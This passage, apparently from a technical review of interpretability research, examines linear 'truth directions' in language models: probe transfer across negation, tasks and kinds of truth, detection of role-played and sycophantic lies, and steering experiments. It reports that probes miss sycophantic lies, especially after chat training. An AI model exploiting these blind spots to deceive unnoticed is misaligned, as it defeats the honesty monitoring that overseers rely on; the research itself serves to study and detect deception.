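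This analysis could easily miss weaker directions, because six topics give only six independent true-false differences for each kind of statement. Another test found some further structure. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new direction trained on city statements didn't transfer to other topics, but one trained with conjunctions added also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. They therefore claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

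They turned the account into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction:

1. Fit the general direction *g*.
2. Use logistic regression to find a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, whether true or false.
3. Compute each training statement's scores along these two directions.
4. Train logistic regression on the two scores.

TTPD does not use *f*. The classifier uses the second score only to shift its threshold, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different ones. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on affirmative and negated statements.

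| Classifier | Unseen topics | Role-played lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Mean difference with a fitted threshold | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

Since the balanced mean difference is parallel to *g*, the gap of 2 to 3 points between the first two rows comes almost entirely from the adjustable threshold. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* leaves TTPD out of its comparisons partly because TTPD's outputs looked much like those of the mean difference.

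The lies came from 26 scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent is selling a house with a hidden termite problem. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand, and the test used only the 104 that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. The prompts that led to lies differ systematically from those that led to truthful replies, so the scores may partly reflect the prompt. But the classifiers were trained on plain facts and could not have learned that difference from them, so the result is better evidence than it would be for a probe trained on role-play.

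In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found the same reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. An affirmative direction scored 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If *g* and *f* were at right angles, this would mean that *f* is about 1.6 times as long as *g*.

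When *f* is long and the data mix affirmative and negated statements, methods that don't use labels can find the direction that flips with polarity instead of the general one. Vicidomini subtracted the hidden states within pairs of true and false sentences, some pairs affirmative and some negated, and took the direction along which the differences were largest. Its cosine similarity was 0.959 to the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 to the general one.

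### The role of the model and the layer

A probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones when the polarity-sensitive gap is the longer one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* shows that whether this happens depends on the model. In eight Llama models, the researchers trained probes on each topic's affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

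| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The researchers tried four kinds of probe, from the mean difference to a small neural network, and got nearly the same results with each in all but the weakest models. They therefore disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann about the cause of the inconsistency. They think it is in the language model, and that a better probing technique wouldn't remove it. Of the two directions, *g* outgrows *f* in more capable models.

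The threshold for success was low (an AUROC of 0.51 would pass), and the researchers tested only one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters a great deal. They measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. In layer 12, both explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative city statements transferred well to negated ones.

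Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transitional stage. This suggests that the early layers represent whether the city and the country match, and the middle layers then incorporate the "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also used layer 12 or 13 for the 8-billion-parameter models, where the two directions are about equally strong and the worked example predicts an AUROC near 0.5. Some of the failures in those models might therefore disappear a few layers later. This is less likely for Llama-2-7B, where true and false statements on most topics were hardly separated in any layer.

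Negation can be handled with little extra work. Training on both affirmative and negated statements works even in the difficult layers, and some models have a later layer where the problem is smaller.

### Counting, arithmetic and the prompt

Some failures persist in later layers. In layer 25 of the same model, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple city statements transferred to negations and conjunctions but largely failed when the model had to count cities in a list of five. A probe trained on an easier version with two cities, which the model can check by comparing two facts, scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version itself scored 0.82, so the information was there, but along a different direction.

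Probes transferred surprisingly well from arithmetic to geography. A probe trained on equations with a single operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and combined city statements. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly, but their average also reached 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. Equations and city statements share almost no vocabulary, so this is some of the better evidence for a truth direction that isn't tied to a topic.

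The same kind of instruction made probes for plain statements less dependable. Probes trained on bare statements were almost perpendicular to probes trained on the same facts inside a question, while probes trained on differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another. A model apparently arranges its hidden states differently when it has to give a verdict than when it only reads a sentence. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore not work on a prompt that asks for an evaluation.

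Longer lists and equations also make the text longer, so these tasks differ in length as well as difficulty. The four models in the study have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models might compute the counts more cleanly.

### Probes trained on different tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each of seven question-answering tasks and tested it on the other six. Their labels record whether the model's own answer was correct, so the probes detect the model's mistakes rather than false statements in general. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). There was little transfer to or from the biology questions and the two sets of mathematical problems.

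The weight vectors followed the same pattern. The cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions vectors was above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so two vectors with a similarity of 0.4 would have a good deal in common, and the researchers' description of these pairs as "near-orthogonal" is too strong. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained.

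*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a better measure of similarity. For two probes with weights *a* and *b*, and test data with covariance *C*, it computes

*aᵀCb* / √(*aᵀCa* · *bᵀCb*)

This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the test data have variance 1 in the first dimension and 0.0001 in the second. Because the second dimension hardly varies, the correlation between their scores is 0.995. The probes would therefore classify almost all of the test data the same way, even though their cosine similarity is −0.92, which means they point in nearly opposite directions.

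Across pairs of data sets, this measure explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for cosine similarity. This is partly expected, because a probe whose scores nearly match those of a successful probe will also do well. But the result shows that the angle between two weight vectors can't establish whether a model has one direction for truth or many.

The transfer failures in Azizian and colleagues' data are harder to dismiss, because performance fell substantially on every task even when they trained a probe on the other six together. They also searched for the best weighted sum of the six other probes, but it still did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. Seven tasks may be too few to find a probe that transfers, though. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which probes transferred robustly after training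 on more than 40 data sets.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

For its own tests, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* separates five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** "I told the jury the correct information", where the label records whether people generally consider the behaviour right.

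In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, logistic regression probes trained on any one of these kinds of statement worked well on the other four. A language model wrote the first four sets, so they may share a style, but the probes also transferred to the ethical statements, which come from an older collection.

The researchers then built two sets of lies. The first set contained sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, once plainly and once after an introduction in which the user claims expertise and names an answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted that as a lie. In the comparison cases, the introduction and question were the same but the model kept its answer. For the second set, they put an instruction to pretend to be dishonest before simple statements. Because the user expects falsehoods under that instruction, the researchers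 counted true statements as the lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both sets. This is odd for the second set, where the labels are reversed. A probe that tracked literal truth and ignored the instruction would score near 0 there, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score near 1. A score around 0.5 suggests that the instruction mixes up literal truth and honesty or disturbs the direction itself.

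Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to make sycophantic lies even harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Companies use this later training to make models helpful in conversation, and it appears to make the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Even in the base models, a sycophancy detector would need to be trained on examples of sycophancy.

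### What a probe trained on everything can prove

A probe trained on all the domains at once, including both kinds of lie, performed about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this as proof that a domain-general direction exists and that probes trained on single domains fail to find it.

A joint probe can succeed on several tasks even if they share no representation of truth. Suppose that four tasks have truth directions at right angles to each other. Each task has a gap of 4 between true and false statements along its own direction, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Each direction then has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own task, and the sum of the four directions has an AUROC of Φ(4/√8) = 0.92 on every task. On a fifth task whose direction is at right angles to these four, the sum would score 0.5, the same as chance.

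Azizian and colleagues got similar results. A probe trained on all seven tasks together worked almost as well as separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights, but leaving a task out of the training hurt performance. They took this as evidence against a universal direction, although in both studies the joint probe found a direction that works on every domain in its training data. Only domains left out of the training can provide evidence on whether the model itself represents anything general.

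By that standard, the evidence is mixed. The five kinds of truth meet it, because a probe trained on one works on the others without being trained on them. Sycophantic lies, mathematical problems and counting do not meet it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, researchers also tried to isolate directions that differ in how many domains they cover. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction was between 85 and 100 percent accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed these general directions, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained a probe on each domain alone. The resulting directions were highly accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. In another experiment, they removed everything a linear probe could use for one kind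 of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked on their own domain but transferred to only some of the others.

The name "spectrum" refers to this mixture of directions, some of which work in all domains, some in a few and some in only one. But the successive directions shouldn't be counted as separate features of the model, for the same reason that Li and colleagues' second probe shouldn't be.

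The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, and added a fixed multiple of each direction in layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05 and 0.93, so neither would often change the model's answer. The test also favours directions from factual data sets, since all the questions are factual, and the direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Still, the result fits the researchers' suggested explanation that the general direction is a sum of specific ones.

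### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes assume that a model treats each statement as either true or false, but a model may have no information either way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) added such cases by using invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

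They gave the mean difference and TTPD a way to abstain. A calibration step turned each score into a set of plausible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. Both methods still often classified statements about invented things as confidently true or false. A single score has no natural value for such statements, because a score in the middle could mean that the model is undecided, that Staakess never appeared in its training data, or that the probe doesn't work on this kind of sentence.

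Their own method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, each separating one of the labels "true", "false" and "neither" from the other two. It also searches for the most informative tokens in the sentence instead of relying on the last one. It classified all three kinds of statement better than the binary probes and transferred better between the data sets.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions from these probes aren't exact opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. The third class, undecidable statements, could produce this result on its own. If the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average undecidable one at (0, 1), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites. But the "true" probe has to separate true statements from both other classes, so its mean difference is (1.5,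 −0.5). The "false" probe's is (−1.5, −0.5), and the cosine similarity between the two is −0.8 instead of −1. The finding is therefore clearer evidence for a separate "neither" direction than for separate truth and falsehood directions. The "neither" direction might partly detect unfamiliar names, since all the undecidable statements contain them.

In the study's causal test, the researchers cut off a statement before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the hidden state forwards and backwards along a direction. They recorded the change in log probability for the correct ending, "Latvia", and for a random ending of the same length as a control. They counted only the difference between the two changes as an effect on truth, because a shift that makes every word more likely affects both endings equally. They divided this difference by the unexplained variation in the measurements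 to get a normalised interaction effect, which has no fixed maximum. Pooled over all models and data sets, it was 0.155 for the mean difference, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.439 for the "true" direction of sAwMIL.

The gap between the mean difference and TTPD is puzzling because the mean difference should be almost parallel to TTPD's general direction on data with balanced polarity. This gap may come from details such as the choice of layer. The small gap between TTPD and sAwMIL suggests that a method can find a direction that influences the model's output and still classify poorly when some statements have no truth value.

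### One axis for facts the model knows

Vicidomini argues, by contrast, that when a model knows a fact, one axis carries its truth value, and extra dimensions matter only for unknown or mixed material. The axis is the direction along which the differences within true-false pairs are largest. Vicidomini compares it with a logistic regression probe on the full hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
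|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model can reproduce | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini infers from the growing gap that the number of dimensions depends on what the model knows and on how varied the statements are.

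But the full probe is itself a single direction, so the gap only measures how much better a fitted direction is than a simple summary. Covariance among the hidden states can cause this gap by itself. The gap is also substantial on known facts, where going from 0.938 to 0.989 removes 82 percent of the wrongly ordered pairs, compared with 30 percent for CounterFact and 56 percent for the mixture.

The pattern is also uneven across the 14 models in the study, the largest of which have about 3 billion parameters. The paper reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge increases. Its figures show this for the two Llama-3.2 models, but in the Gemma and Granite pairs, the model with more knowledge of CounterFact facts had the larger gap.

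The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that one direction can be enough for known facts of a single polarity. On affirmative statements, adding the second-largest direction of the differences raised AUROC by at most 0.003 on the common facts and on CounterFact. The study's results on negation show that a single direction has to be the right one when the data include both affirmative and negated statements.

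### Testing whether a second direction is needed

A failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that one direction is too few, since the training data may simply have been too narrow. For polarity, a more decisive test compares the best single direction with what two directions could achieve:

1. Write every fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, each true and false), and keep all four on the same side of the split between training and test data.
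2. From the training facts, compute an affirmative, a negated and a balanced direction. Use the same method and the same number of statements for each, because a direction from fewer statements is noisier.
3. On the held-out facts, measure the AUROC of each direction on each polarity separately.
4. Subtract the balanced direction's AUROC from that of the polarity's own direction, with a bootstrap interval over facts. This is the gain from switching directions according to polarity.
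5. Repeat the comparison in several layers, since the answer can change within a few of them.

In the worked example, the gain is 0.94 − 0.76 = 0.18. A gain close to zero would mean that balanced training has solved the problem. A classifier that uses the scores along both directions must be able to reverse the weight of the second score for negated statements, for example by multiplying that score by *p*. A linear classifier given only the two scores can't do this, and it still uses a single direction, because a weighted sum of two dot products is itself a single dot product.

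Researchers can make the same comparison between domains, but they should also compute a direction from several domains and test it on one they left out.

| Result on a domain | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another domain's direction does about as well as its own | One direction covers both | Empirical and fictional statements |
| Single domains transfer poorly, but several others together transfer well | A shared direction exists, and narrow training data hid it | Conjunctions, after training on both polarities |
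| Only training data that include the domain work | The joint probe may be adding up separate directions | Sycophantic lies |
| Even joint training falls well short of the domain's own direction | One direction is not enough | The worked example, with gaps of 1 and 2 |

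## Changing the model's answers along the direction

A probe can classify statements almost perfectly along a direction that has no influence on the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists three ways this can happen. The probe may detect a property that only correlates with the intended one, later layers may never use the information it detects, or a flexible enough probe may fit noise. Testing on held-out statements usually exposes fitted noise, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

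*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a calculation to show that a score can separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still depend on something other than truth. Let *T* be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let *N* be 1 if the statement has some other property, such as being about a famous city, and 0 otherwise. Under the score *T* + 0.9*N*, every true statement gets at least 1 and every false one at most 0.9, so this score has an AUROC of 1, as does *T* alone. But a push that raises *T* + 0.9*N* by 0.9 might only make the city seem more famous.

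In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. They compared the features that a truth probe weights most heavily with those that most affect the model's behaviour, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 percent for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

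Probe accuracy, whether high or low, does not reliably predict whether changing the hidden states will change a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states over the objects, but replacing those states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count.

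### The intervention test

To find out whether a direction influences the answers, researchers shift hidden states along it while the model is running. Marks and Tegmark used this procedure:

1. Compute a direction from one set of statements, such as the cities set. Scale it so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same probe score as the average true one.
2. Test it on another topic, in their case the Spanish translations. The prompts have the same form as in the patching experiment.
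3. Record the probability of "TRUE" as the next word minus that of "FALSE". Call the average of this difference *D*⁺ for true statements and *D*⁻ for false ones.
4. Run the false statements again, adding the scaled direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement, in the middle layers where activation patching had shown a strong effect. Call the new average *E*⁻.
5. Run the true statements again, subtracting the direction instead. Call the new average *E*⁺.

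The normalised indirect effect compares the change with the original gap between true and false statements:

false to true: (*E*⁻ − *D*⁻) / (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻)

true to false: (*E*⁺ − *D*⁺) / (*D*⁻ − *D*⁺)

Suppose *D*⁺ is 0.8 and *D*⁻ is −0.6, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.1. The effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. If subtracting the direction lowers the average for true statements from 0.8 to −0.6, the effect is 1, and the model now rejects true statements as firmly as it normally rejects false ones. A value above 1 means it rejects them more firmly. Because the formula uses averages, a value of 0.5 can mean either that half the statements switched completely or that all of them moved halfway.

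### Marks and Tegmark's results

The table gives the normalised indirect effects for logistic regression and the mean difference. The last two rows use directions computed from likely and unlikely text instead of true and false statements.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
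| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
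| Larger and smaller than | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference had a much larger effect than logistic regression with every training set. This gap did not show in the truth probes' accuracy, since they classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly closed. Every truth direction switched the model's answers on true statements almost completely to false, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on this measure for the cities set. Contrast-consistent search, which Marks and Tegmark tested only on the two sets with opposites, usually had an effect closer to that of logistic regression.

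Marks and Tegmark were surprised that adding "smaller than" statements weakened the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, because it made the probes more accurate on the same Spanish statements. The length of the added vector may explain this. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so the mean differences largely cancel in the combined set and leave only a short vector to add. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separate along a common direction, and combining them barely weakened the effect.

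### The length of the push

The scaling rule in step 1 also gives a fitted probe a shorter push than the mean difference. Let *u* be the probe's direction with length 1 and *t* the length of the push. The rule requires

*u* · (μ₀ + *tu*) = *u* · μ₁

and since *u* · *u* = 1, this gives

*t* = *u* · (μ₁ − μ₀) = *u* · δ = ‖δ‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the probe and the mean difference. For the mean difference itself, the angle is zero and the push is the whole of δ. For any other probe, the push is shorter by the factor cos φ. It also points partly away from δ, so its component along δ is only ‖δ‖ cos² φ.

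| Cosine between probe and mean difference | Length of push, relative to δ | Component along δ, relative to δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 94% | 88% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.41 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.07 | 7% | 0.5% |

Published cosines vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average for honesty of 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The study of conflicting instructions mentioned earlier found an average of 0.069.

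For the cities direction in LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression had 17 percent of the mean difference's false-to-true effect (0.13 against 0.77). If the model responded in proportion to the component along δ, a cosine of 0.41 between the probe's direction and δ, or an angle of about 66 degrees, would produce this gap. The response needn't be proportional, but the calculation shows that the table can't separate how much of the gap comes from a less effective direction and how much from a weaker push. The near-tie in the larger model is just as hard to interpret, because once a push has switched nearly all the answers, a stronger or better-aimed one can't do much more.

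The rule is still reasonable for a single probe, since it tests whether the gap that the probe measures is enough to change the answer. Ranking two directions requires a common measure of strength, such as length. But comparing them at equal length could favor the one that disrupts the model more, because a model can be far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

### Probing and steering at an equal side effect

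Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions when their side effects on unrelated text were equal. They varied λ, which controls the covariance correction, using 13 values between the discriminant and the mean difference, and also included the mean difference itself. They tested each direction both as a probe and as a push on the same held-out questions and reviews.

A push replaced the hidden state *h* with *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*, where *w* is a direction of length 1. At *a* = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the hidden state. The comparison had four steps:

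1. Apply the push to 200 neutral sentences and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*₀/*p*₁), where *p*₀ is a word's probability without the push and *p*₁ its probability with it, and each word counts in proportion to *p*₀.
2. Set a budget equal to the divergence that the mean difference causes at *a* = 0.1. For Gemma they used *a* = 0.01, because its hidden states are much longer.
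3. Test every other direction at six strengths and interpolate to estimate its effect at the same budget.
4. For truthfulness, measure the effect as the change in the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood of the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question minus that of the most likely wrong answer. For sentiment, use the log odds of positive against negative words after the start of a review.

The budgets for truthfulness were 0.0013 to 0.0020, which allow only small changes to the model's next-word probabilities. If a model had only two possible next words, moving their probabilities from 50 and 50 percent to 53 and 47 percent would give a divergence of about 0.0018.

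The best probes had λ near τ, the average within-class variance. The directions that changed the model's answers most had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which made them much closer to the mean difference. The table gives the effect of the mean difference and expresses the effects of three other directions as a share of that effect.

| Concept | Model | Mean difference, log units | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
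|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

The best truthfulness probe moved the answer margin only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. The angle between the two directions accounts for much of this gap. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect relative to the mean difference by multiplying the cosine of the angle between them by the relative strength of the push allowed under the budget. Directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and their pushes could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the mean difference's. For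 example, with a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the predicted effect is 42 percent. Across the family, the predictions closely followed the shape of the measured curves, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. Unlike in Marks and Tegmark's test, the probe received the stronger push here, so a weak push can't explain its smaller effect.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths for each model and concept, using six of the directions. They counted a direction as part of the best range if its result was within one standard error of the best result. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing was, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where steering along the mean difference hardly changed the answers.

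The layer sweep also shows that a probe can work well in a layer where shifting activations along the direction has little effect on the answers. In layer 28 of LLaMA, the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.937, but shifting activations along the mean difference changed the answer margin by only 0.011, compared with 0.455 in layer 10. The budget was larger in layer 28 than in the early layers, so a stricter limit on side effects doesn't explain the drop. The model has probably already used the information by that layer, though a probe can still detect it.

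In Gemma, by contrast, the mean difference classified truthfulness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.596, but pushing along it raised the margin by 0.56. This vector has a large component along which true and false answers vary widely without separating. That component makes the classification worse but has little effect on the model's answers.

The size of the mean difference's advantage depends on the set-up. In the main runs, the steering prompts contained an instruction that the probe texts lacked. Without that instruction, the direction at λ = τ still had only 29 percent of the mean difference's effect in LLaMA and 19 percent in Qwen, but it had 130 percent in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference lost most of its effect there. The strongest direction in Gemma was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, though no longer near it. The large sentiment gains at intermediate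 values of λ also disappeared in two of the three models once the probe and the push used the same text.

A margin change of 0.33 to 0.60 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the best wrong one by about 1.4 to 1.8, often too little to change which answer the model prefers. The study controls for side effects only on neutral sentences, so two directions could still disrupt question answering to different degrees.

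Truthfulness probes also transferred between models better than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. A probe mapped from one model kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the other model's own probe, while a mean difference kept 44 to 69 percent of the steering effect. The maps fitted the truthfulness texts poorly, which may account for part of the loss.

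### Why regression weights fall on quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a fitted probe can end up far from any direction the model uses. Their analysis covers linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a true-or-false label. They describe the hidden states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, so that the weight on each component has a simple formula:

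*w* = *c* / (*v* + *r*/*n*)

Here *c* is the covariance between the component and the target, *v* is the component's variance, *n* is the number of examples, and *r* is the strength of the ridge penalty, the regression version of the L2 penalty. Plain regression has *r* = 0, so it divides by *v* alone.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has variance 1. The model uses one component, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target. Its weight is the covariance divided by the component's variance, or 0.5/4 = 0.125. A second component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target, but sampling error will typically give it a covariance of about 0.01/√8,000 = 0.00011. Its variance is only 0.0001, so its weight is about 1.1, nine times that of the useful component.

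The weight of 1.1 on the second component hardly affects the predictions, because hidden states vary so little along that component. It contributes 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 to the prediction for a typical example, compared with 0.25 from the first component. But the weight vector now points almost entirely along the useless second component. A ridge penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to both variances and changes the weights to 0.095 on the first component and 0.00009 on the second. With true-or-false labels, a very large penalty makes the weight vector point along the difference between the class means, as in logistic regression.

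Emneby and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with people's birth years. Earlier research had found a birth-year direction that influences the model's answers, so a failure would suggest a problem with the probe rather than the lack of a usable direction. They fitted regressions on the hidden states at the last token of the name in 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and changed the first person's hidden state to match the second person's position along that direction. They calculated the expected decade from the probabilities of the next digit. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between this expected decade and the second person's actual one.

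| Direction | Prediction error for birth year | Variance along the direction | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.067 | 0.021 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 3.83 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 8.28 | 6.4 | 0° |

The plain probe predicted birth years best, but its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression nearly halved that loss, bringing it close to the loss for a direction the researchers had trained directly on the results of such swaps. They chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss on the same data, which slightly favours ridge regression, but they chose from only about a dozen directions that regression had already fixed.

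Swaps along the plain direction were also much smaller. The typical difference in position between two random people is √(2 × 0.021), or about 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the ridge direction. To check whether the plain probe had still found something useful, Emneby and colleagues searched the 100 components it weighted most for any combination that influenced the answer, and found none. The search was incomplete, because these components held only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

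Testing on held-out data would have given reason to suspect the plain probe here. When the researchers trained on 80 percent of the examples, the plain probe's error rose from 0.05 on those to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. But the same check would not have exposed the problem in their second test, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There the plain probe predicted held-out examples about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet pushing along the plain probe's direction still had almost no effect.

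This experiment concerns birth years in one language model. Truth probes mostly use logistic regression, usually with some penalty. The same mechanism could still affect them when the penalty is weak, particularly since there are often fewer statements than dimensions. A researcher who wants to steer with a probe can choose its penalty by testing interventions on separate validation examples, as well as by AUROC.

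### Cones of several directions

If one direction can change a model's verdicts, others at right angles to it may do so as well. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for whole sets of such directions. A concept cone with *k* dimensions contains every combination

*v* = *c*₁*b*₁ + *c*₂*b*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*b*ₖ

where the axes *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are at right angles to each other and none of the coefficients is negative. Every direction in the cone should make the model more inclined to call a statement true.

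Yu and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then used gradient descent to find directions that satisfied three goals. Adding a direction to the hidden states of a false statement should produce "Yes", removing it from the hidden states of a true statement should produce "No", and neither change should alter the model's responses to unrelated instructions. To remove a direction *v* of length 1, they replaced each hidden state *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* at every token in every layer.

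To test each cone, they drew 64 random combinations of its axes, each giving one direction. They then measured the answer switching rate, which is the share of correct answers that became wrong after they removed the direction. The table gives the average rates in percent.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
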